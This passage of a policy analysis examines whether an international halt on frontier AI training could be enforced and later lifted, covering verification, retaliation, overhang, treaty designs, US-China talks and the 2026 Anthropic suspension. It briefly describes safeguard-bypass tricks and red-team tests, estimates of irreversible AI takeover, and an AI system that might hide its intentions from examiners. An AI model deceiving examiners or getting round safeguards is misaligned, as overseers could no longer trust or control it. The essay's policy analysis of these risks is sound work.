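What a cheat could gain also depends on how the chips are designed. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, much of the computing goes to running the model to produce attempts. A cheat could do that part on inference chips and use a small number of hidden training chips to update the model. Inference chips that ran only approved models would prevent this because they would not run the updated model. But they would not stop researchers from asking an approved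 model for better training methods and saving the answers for later.

### Threatening to retaliate

Other parties could also make a breach less attractive by threatening to punish it. The mildest response is to resume training, which deprives the violator of its head start but ends the halt. To preserve the halt, they would need a punishment that hurt only the violator. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI treaty, the speaker discusses sanctions and the destruction of the violator's infrastructure.

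Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could deter a bid for dominance even without a treaty. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing a decisive lead in AI would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

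The threat of sabotage or attack suits a breach that takes months at a site too big to hide, because rivals would have time to issue a warning and wait for an answer before using force. But a government can't sabotage a cluster it hasn't found, and it can't take back a model that the breaker has already copied elsewhere. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, governments would also have less time for warnings and would feel pressure to strike on weaker evidence.

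That could turn a false alarm into a war, because a country running only permitted models might treat an attack on its data centre as the start of a wider assault. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either might reasonably doubt that the other would bomb it over a training run. The threat might then fail to deter a breach and still cause a crisis when someone had to decide whether to carry it out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities. These measures would limit the damage, but governments would still need good evidence of what a site was doing.

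### Would progress pile up behind the halt?

A halt on training might not stop companies from buying chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the halt ended, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once. People who study AI call this an overhang. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

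Recent growth rates give an idea of the scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total computing power of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and that training efficiency triples. If both continued through a two-year halt, developers would come out of it with this many times as much effective computing power:

(3.3 × 3)² ≈ 98

| What continues during a two-year halt | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Combined |
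|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 11× | 9× | 98× |
| Research only | none | 9× | 9× |
| Chip production only | 11× | none | 11× |
| Neither | none | none | none |

The top row is an upper bound. Research would slow down if nobody could test ideas on large models, and companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. Many of the chips they did buy would be needed to serve customers.

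An overhang also increases the gain from breaking the halt. If the halt ended for everyone on the same day, all the leading developers would speed up together, but a developer that broke it after two years would speed up alone, and it would gain more with each further year it waited. Finke adds that if the halt had a known end date, developers who were confident it would lapse could prepare in advance.

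Supporters of a halt can reply that the chips and methods would have arrived anyway. Without a halt, developers would have used them as they came and reached the same abilities sooner. The overhang may use up some of the time that a halt gains, but not necessarily all of it. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. A reader objected that the obstacle in most technologies is research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, so the lack of precedents isn't very reassuring.

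*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a case in which catching up quickly makes a pause safer. In its model, a laboratory faces one danger for each month it keeps an AI system of a given ability and another for each step up to a more capable system. The first danger continues during a pause, but afterwards the laboratory has extra computing power, so it spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 later.

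The benefit shrinks if the pause comes later, because the model the laboratory holds is more dangerous by then. In the same scenario, a pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total risk. This is a concern for capability-triggered halts, which tend to come late. The result also assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If safety checks failed more often when developers rushed, even an early pause could increase the total risk. The calculation leaves out safety research done during the pause, which is the main reason most supporters want one.

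The size of an overhang depends partly on how the halt is designed. The hardwired pause would prevent most of the build-up in training chips, and might leave the world with fewer of them than when the pause began. A build-up of better methods is harder to prevent, since researchers can write them down and wait for the pause to end.

### What the United States and China have agreed since September

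In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom, the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what information the two sides would share.

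Bessent suggested the talks might cover AI agents that nobody could control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups other than governments. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

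Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for such a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. During a halt, the channel could let a government ask about a suspicious data centre before retaliating. But it relies on governments to report honestly, so it would be little use for catching one that was cheating.

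After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said both leaders wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*), but at the same summit he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

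None of these agreements limits training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The IFP report on automated AI research recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, without either side having to sign one yet.

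On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The restrictions should lengthen the time China would need to break out of a halt. They also leave Washington with less to withhold if China broke the halt, though Washington could offer to lift some restrictions in return for China joining.

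## Could an AI halt be lifted once it was safe to do so?

Governments could decide to lift an AI halt, but probably not if somebody first had to prove that more capable AI was safe, or if any major power could veto the restart. An automatic end date would avoid both problems, but it might end the halt while the danger remained.

### How a halt could get stuck

The MIRI draft treaty has most of the features that would make a halt hard to end. It has no expiry date. Raising its limits takes the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. A review conference would meet every three years but, like the whaling commission's review of its ban, wouldn't have to change anything. Scher and colleagues wrote the rules this way so that short-term pressure couldn't loosen the limits. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal but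 might not be long enough.

The draft doesn't fix the conditions for ending the halt, but Scher and colleagues suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous models.
- A single AI project, under worldwide monitoring, proceeds with caution.

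Governments might add more, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Each addition makes the list harder to complete. Suppose that each of the four conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met within 20 years, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. The chance of meeting them all is then:

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

The 70 per cent figure is invented, and in practice progress on one condition would probably help with the others, but the halt stays in force if even one condition stays unmet.

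The methods would be especially hard to agree on, because a method that controls today's models might fail on far more capable ones, which nobody could train for testing during the halt. The draft lets its technical body permit larger training runs for safety evaluations, but either the United States or China could veto those runs.

Officials would also have personal reasons to wait. If they lifted the halt and an AI system caused a disaster, everyone would know whom to blame. If they kept it and a cure arrived ten years late, the patients who died in the meantime would never know that they could have been saved. Suppose that lifting the halt brings a gain of G and a chance p of a disaster that costs D. The public is better off lifting it if:

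pD < G

An official who takes all the blame for a disaster, but gets credit for only a share k of the gain, will lift it only if:

pD < kG

If k is a tenth, the official will want the risk to be ten times lower than the public interest requires before lifting the halt. AI companies would press for an earlier end, and if they pressed hard enough, officials might lift the halt too early.

### Seven ways to end a halt

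In the most detailed work on this problem, a study from July 2026, Finke surveyed eight agreements and found none with criteria for ending it once it had done its job. The eight are the two ozone treaties (counted as one), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Paris climate agreement, the ban on biological weapons and four nuclear treaties: START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. START had a fixed 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit but let either side leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

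Because there are few precedents to copy, Finke proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition. It is accurate if the parties can meet it only when the risks have fallen, even though some companies will try to satisfy it on paper. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if it lets a country withdraw when its government changes its mind. It has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke thinks governments would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

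| How the halt would end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition; all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| On a fixed date, unless the parties extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
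| When a single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| After enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| On conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for lifting a halt rates highly on both accuracy and verifiability. Everyone can check whether a set date has passed, but that doesn't show that AI has become safe. Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is much closer to what people care about but harder to measure.

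Even the medium grade for verifying preparedness looks generous. Finke describes an experiment in which testers with strong incentives spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties to a halt had agreed to lift it once no tester succeeded on all ten, they would have lifted it after the first round, while the system was still vulnerable.

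An expert council could judge preparedness as a whole, but governments might not accept its verdict, since they could disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk is tolerable. Finke also expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

Some of the other conditions would be easy to manipulate. If the halt ended after a period without AI incidents, anyone who wanted to prolong it could cause one. If it ended when a global AI project included a particular country, that country could keep the halt going by staying out.

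Finke also raises the possibility of a restriction that never needs lifting. Governments will eventually want to relax a limit on training compute, because it forbids harmless models along with dangerous ones. A ban on a specific ability, such as a model copying itself without human help, could stay in place because it forbids only what people fear. A capability-triggered halt could work this way if it stopped only models that had the triggering ability, but developers can't reliably tell beforehand which training runs will produce that ability.

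### Five years, then a decision

Nobody can yet write a good condition about preparedness, so Finke would leave writing one until later. The halt would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

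This design makes it hard for the first stage to become permanent. No party can prolong the halt just by refusing to agree, because it ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. But the party most eager to resume training can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the halt to end. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase without the rest.

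If the parties agreed on conditions, the halt would presumably continue until they had met them. That second stage could become hard to end for the same reasons as the halt in the MIRI draft. Waiting five years to set the conditions would give researchers time to learn more about safety, but by then each government would also know which conditions its own companies could meet, and would bargain accordingly.

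A fixed end date also weakens compliance as it approaches, because a party caught cheating has less left to lose. The repeated game gives a rough idea of how much. In it, *c*, *g* and *d* were a party's monthly payoffs from complying, from an unnoticed breach and from having no restraint. If the halt has *m* months left and the detection lag is *L* months, breaking it pays when:

m < L × (g − d)/(c − d)

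This ignores discounting. With the earlier invented values (*g* = 6, *c* = 3, *d* = 1), the right-hand side is 2.5*L*. If the others would notice a secret training run after six weeks, a party gains by breaking the halt only in about its last four months. If they would need a year to discover secret research, a party gains by breaking it during the last two and a half years, which is half the length of Finke's halt. A party that expects its rivals to cheat near the end may also decide to cheat before they do. The possible two-year extension helps because it makes the end date uncertain.

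Finke notes that governments might also have to extend the restrictions to cover preparations for the end date, which would make the halt harder to enforce. Companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

The right to withdraw protects a country from being stuck in a halt while an outsider catches up. Finke recommends four months' notice because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The parties could therefore stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips and started building. Four months is shorter than about 70 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

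But if the United States or China gave notice, the other would probably treat that as an extraordinary event and give notice too. The halt would then end in four months, without anyone having broken it. The notice period would leave some time for talks. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice ran out, though it left ten years later.

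Scher and colleagues' draft would make leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After that, other countries could sabotage or attack its AI projects if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. This might deter a small country, but the United States and China would have to enforce the rule, and neither could easily make the other hand over its chips. Such terms would also make governments more reluctant to join.

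### Waiting for rules instead of proof

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a pause with a more modest goal. The US government would require AI companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The pause would be a stopgap until the government had rules under which training could resume. The group suggests several possibilities:

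- **Limits on computing power.** Companies would use at least 70 per cent of it to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- **Limits on AI researchers.** Companies could use only AI models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- **Limits on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to stay below a maximum.

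This pause would be much easier to end than one under the MIRI draft, because a government can write rules and hire auditors even if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. The two pauses in biology ended in a similar way. Companies would also have less time to get around a short pause, though the AI Futures Project warns that they might generate training data beforehand to use later.

A stopgap can still become permanent if its replacement needs wide agreement, as the whaling commission's inspection scheme did. The American government could avoid this problem at first, because it could replace a domestic pause without any other country's approval. But the AI Futures Project wants to make the rules international as soon as possible, and other governments would then have a say in replacing them.

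The larger worry is that rules don't make training safe. To illustrate the limit on risk, the AI Futures Project supposes that developing AI at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that its rules could cut this to about 40 per cent. Under those assumptions, each of three leading companies could create roughly a 1 per cent risk of takeover every month. The group stresses that it is very uncertain about the numbers. But if they were right, lifting the pause because the government was ready to regulate AI would still leave about a 40 per cent chance of takeover.

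### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has already stopped one company from offering its most capable models and then let it start again. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.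 Its older models stayed available.

The dispute was over how serious a weakness Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports instead that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government hadn't published its order, so outsiders couldn't easily tell which account was right.

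The government eased the restrictions on 26 June, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted them completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. Two things seem to have persuaded officials:

- **A technical fix.** Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported trick more than 99 per cent of the time. Government researchers tested it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks more harmless requests than before.
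- **Promises about future models.** Anthropic agreed to give the government early access for testing and to report serious weaknesses quickly. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, add that it also promised to work with officials on "protocols and standards".

This was encouraging in one respect, because officials didn't wait for proof of safety. Anthropic says that probably no model can resist every attempt to get around its safeguards, and the government accepted a good fix for the weakness at issue. But the company could fix that weakness in days and test the fix on the model itself, whereas ending a training halt would require people to trust safeguards for models that didn't exist yet.

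The suspension was also much easier to lift than an international halt would be. One government had imposed it on one company, so no rival power had to agree to lift it. Customers had lost a product they were using, which put pressure on both sides to settle. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown was expensive and that critics accused the government of giving Chinese developers time to catch up. A training halt would deprive people of models they had never used, so fewer would complain.

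The order restricted access to the models but didn't forbid training, so the case isn't evidence of how a company would respond to months without training. Anthropic complained that there was no common standard for how serious such weaknesses were or for when governments should act. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on when to stop, the two sides had to argue about whether the suspension was justified while it was already under way, and they settled the terms for ending it in private.

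Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites the episode as evidence that stopping one company achieves little, since rival systems could already find the same flaws. If Anthropic's account is right, that overlap means the government acted on weak grounds, but rivals may still have lacked Mythos 5's most advanced abilities, which the trick never exposed.

### When one country votes no

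Suppose ten countries, with one vote each, agreed to a halt after evaluators correctly found that a model could do AI research without human help. Five years later, safeguards have improved enough that training can safely resume. Nine countries want to lift the halt, but China votes no. It may distrust the tests, or it may be behind and want to stop American companies from getting further ahead.

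A good rule should also handle the opposite case, where the safeguards still don't work and only one country wants to resume. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Rule | Safeguards work, one country wants to continue the halt | Safeguards don't work, one country wants to end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halt continues; lifting it takes a unanimous vote | Continues, and has ossified | Continues |
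| Halt continues; lifting it takes three-quarters | Lifted, 9 votes to 1 | Continues |
| Halt expires; renewing it takes a unanimous vote | Expires | Expires too early |
| Halt expires; renewing it takes three-quarters | Expires | Renewed, 9 votes to 1 |
| Halt expires with no chance of renewal | Expires | Expires too early |

A three-quarters vote gives the right result whether the halt continues or expires by default. A unanimity rule lets any one country force the default outcome. A halt that expires and cannot be renewed gives the right result only if the safeguards happen to be ready by then.

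The three-quarters rule loses its advantage over unanimity if only the United States and China have a vote, as they initially would under the MIRI draft, because three-quarters of two votes requires both. If they disagree, the default applies. Weighting votes by computing power could have the same effect, since any country with more than a quarter of the total could block a decision alone.

A country that lost the vote might not accept the result, even if only ten countries were voting. When the whaling commission outvotes a member, that member gives up some whale meat or compromises on a principle. But if China believed that the other nine countries were about to train a model that could kill its citizens, it might threaten to sabotage their data centres. If the United States badly wanted to resume training, it could leave a halt that the other nine had just renewed. A three-quarters rule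 therefore works best when the outvoted country can tolerate losing.

Lifting the halt in stages would make losing a vote easier to accept. Finke imagines raising the compute limit gradually, so that the parties have to agree only that slightly larger models are safe, and can study those before raising it again. Officials would then have evidence from models close to the ones they were about to permit. But if the limit tripled each time, going from 10²⁴ FLOP to the 5 × 10²⁶ that GPT-6 Astra may have used would take six decisions. If these had to be unanimous, any country could block each one. And if the halt had replaced training chips with inference-only ones, companies would have to wait for new training chips even after every country had agreed.

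## Where do supporters and sceptics of a pause disagree?

Most people on both sides accept that a pause could fail, but they worry about different failures. Some supporters mainly fear that a pause would end before anyone could control more capable AI. Some sceptics fear that it would never end, and others fear that rivals would break it while their own country obeyed.

### Four positions

Supporters of a long halt think superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it soon. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they would set no time limit but seem to want superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, say a halt could have to last decades because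 the science is so immature. The Future of Life Institute would prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and the public accepts it (Hardin 2026, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Public opposition could therefore prolong a halt even after researchers had solved the technical problem.

Others want a shorter or narrower restraint. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence for decades, favours a brief pause at a late stage. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow down together. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty with a capability trigger, which would restrict development only if models came too close to causing global threats.

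Among the sceptics, the researcher Matthew Barnett has made the fullest case that a pause might become permanent. Treasury Secretary Bessent worries more about China overtaking American laboratories, and Amodei seems to share that worry.

| Position | Held by | Failure they most want to avoid | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | Yudkowsky, Soares, Scher and colleagues | The halt ends while AI is still unsafe | A worldwide halt, perhaps for decades |
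| Limited delay | Bostrom, the AI Futures Project | Developers rush, or a badly designed halt backfires | A short late pause, or a joint slowdown |
| Sceptical, fearing permanence | Barnett | The halt never ends | Compulsory insurance and licences |
| Sceptical, fearing defection | Bessent, probably Amodei | Rivals overtake the countries that obey | Keep the American lead; Amodei would also pace development |

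### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett distinguishes technology moratoria that ended quickly from those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria include the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among the indefinite bans, along with the moratoria on human cloning and heritable human gene editing.

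He put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at 10 to 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no predictable end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as AI that could do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments might ban AI outright because people feared it. They might extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when a three-month moratorium became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, which he thinks is roughly what happened to new nuclear power in the United States.

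Barnett expected a temporary pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He doubted that researchers could meet a strict standard of proof within decades. People who feared for their jobs might also want to keep the pause. The overhang would make restarting look more dangerous each year.

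Barnett's second argument is that a pause would be hard to enforce. He compares it to the effort to eliminate tax havens, which survive because any country that offers low taxes attracts money from the rest. A country that built advanced AI alone would gain far more. He thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, so he doubts that ordinary treaties could restrain every country for long.

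Enforcement would also get harder as training became cheaper. Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. This happens to be the most that the MIRI draft would allow. Even a ban that raised the price of computing hardware by 1,000 per cent, to 11 times its old level, might gain only about a decade. If the price then halved every two to three years, as it has since 1945, the increase would disappear in:

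log₂ 11 × (2 to 3 years) ≈ 7 to 10 years

Better algorithms would shorten this period. Barnett cites an estimate from computer vision that the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of training a given model would return to its old level in about two years.

To stop this, governments worldwide would have to restrict what researchers could study and publish. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a world government with the powers of a police state. As an illustration, he cites Bostrom's imagined world in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Barnett doesn't accuse supporters of wanting this, but he thinks the damage to institutions could outlast the pause. Similarly, East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification.

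### Testing Barnett's argument

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, so Barnett put it in the wrong class. The 1963 treaty came only after both superpowers had resumed testing, and it allowed underground tests, which the moratorium had covered. The treaty therefore did not simply turn the moratorium into law.

The mistake matters because his two classes don't include a moratorium that breaks down. Whaling is a better example of a pause that became indefinite, but it also shows how much easier such a pause is to sustain when there is little to gain from breaking it. The same is probably true of human cloning. These cases support Barnett's claim that a pause can last, but they are weak evidence about a pause that a major power badly wants to leave.

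His two arguments also concern different lengths of time. Under his definition, a ten-year delay with no set end date would be an indefinite pause, but he says only a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a world government. Readers who combine the two arguments could wrongly conclude that he gave a global police state a 10 to 50 per cent chance.

People who replied to the essay raised several objections:

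- Governments would rather end a pause than accept a police state. If so, the need for one makes a lasting pause less likely, not totalitarianism more likely. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies.
- Governments could monitor chips and the factories that make them instead of everybody's conversations. A tenfold price rise would also discourage companies from developing better hardware, so the old trend might not continue.
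- A pause need not forbid everything until researchers have proved that all AI is safe. Experts could approve particular systems as they learned more.

The last reply answers the claim that a pause must wait for an impossible proof, but officials would still have to decide which systems to approve, and they could be just as cautious about individual systems as about AI in general. The reply about chips is stronger for the first decade than for later ones, because it doesn't solve the problem of cheap training on ordinary machines.

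### How long would Bostrom wait?

Bostrom asks when people now alive should want somebody to launch superintelligence, leaving aside everyone who might be born later. He assumes that a successful launch would let medicine stop ageing. People's average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400, which is how long someone would live on average with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

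(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. But launching now or never aren't the only choices, since waiting allows time for safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. People should wait until the gain in safety from another year no longer outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes. In his simplest model, the best delay is:

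t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which it declines. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the logarithm is negative, people should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
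| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Under the model, launching can be worthwhile even when the danger is high. If safety research cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, it implies that people should launch once the chance of killing everyone fell to about 19 per cent. The delay is usually somewhat longer in more elaborate versions, in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter in versions in which life after the launch is much better.

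Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of human-level work, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, the late start of a capability-triggered halt is an advantage. The earlier calculation, in which a late pause increased the total risk, left out safety research, which is Bostrom's main reason to wait.

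The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Barnett notes that Bostrom argued two decades ago that a delay of over ten million years could be justified if it cut extinction risk by one percentage point. Bostrom gave full weight to the vast number of people who might live in the future. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. According to a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. The paper is a good answer to people who assume delay has no downside, but it isn't enough to determine how long governments should wait.

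### The case for Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it Plan A because it describes what governments should do, not what the group predicts they will do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, considers it the least bad plan he knows of, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

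Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the deal would work. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move those to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies would keep training models, up to a ceiling that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work on making superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies would have to disclose everything except their models' weights (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

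The AI Futures Project prefers this to a complete stop, which it calls Plan S, because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two. International agreements often collapse. A government might secretly train dangerous AI on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips, though the group calculates that this would take more than a decade. And as training came to need less computing power, people would eventually be able to build dangerous systems on equipment too small to track.

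Plan A is also meant to reduce what people lose by delaying AI. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, while by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". If these forecasts are right, people would get most of the benefits they want from AI while they waited. If growth were much slower, they would lose more by waiting than Kokotajlo's group expect, but there might also be less need for Plan A.

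*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan never says how the American and Chinese governments would decide what to ban. In one scene, American regulators want to forbid a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a deal. During such arguments, either side could threaten to destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The critic compares this to a regularly scheduled Cuban missile crisis. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether a training run was dangerous, and those experts might disagree.

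One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement with so little structure would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better one. That comparison is fair if both countries join, but the missing rules could keep them from doing so. The critic also doubts that China would accept such intrusive monitoring when it is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in many other industries. The author conceded that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up or didn't see a gap of a few months as dangerous. The United States would then have more reason to seek a deal.

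Surveillance is another worry, because governments would have access to the data centres that run nearly all AI. The plan would let consumers use some AI services that kept no record of their requests. But the critic calculates from the plan's proposed limits that chips with even partial privacy guarantees could number 100 million H100-equivalents, about 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion without any. The author said the plan would still work with far more private use, so this objection applies more to the details than to the slowdown itself.

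Supporters of a full stop object that Plan A lets too much research continue. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that publishing research could spread a method efficient enough to train superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers could share. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system was safe. And if officials from both countries knew a method that the public didn't, either government could use it in a hidden project.

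### Can a sceptic fear both failures?

A sceptic can consistently fear both that a halt would collapse too early and that it would last too long. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of early collapse is 50 per cent and the chance of lasting too long is 30 per cent. The halt would then have only a 20 per cent chance of ending at the right time, which would be a good reason to oppose it. But a sceptic can't call both outcomes very likely for the same halt, because only one can happen and their chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

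The design of a halt also affects which failure is more likely. Bostrom points out that tight global enforcement would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, which increases the danger of a permanent ban. With looser enforcement, development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. He also thinks competition would usually keep officials from delaying a launch forever, unless one actor or a single international body controlled the decision. People who assume weak enforcement when discussing cheating and perfect enforcement when discussing permanence are describing two different halts.

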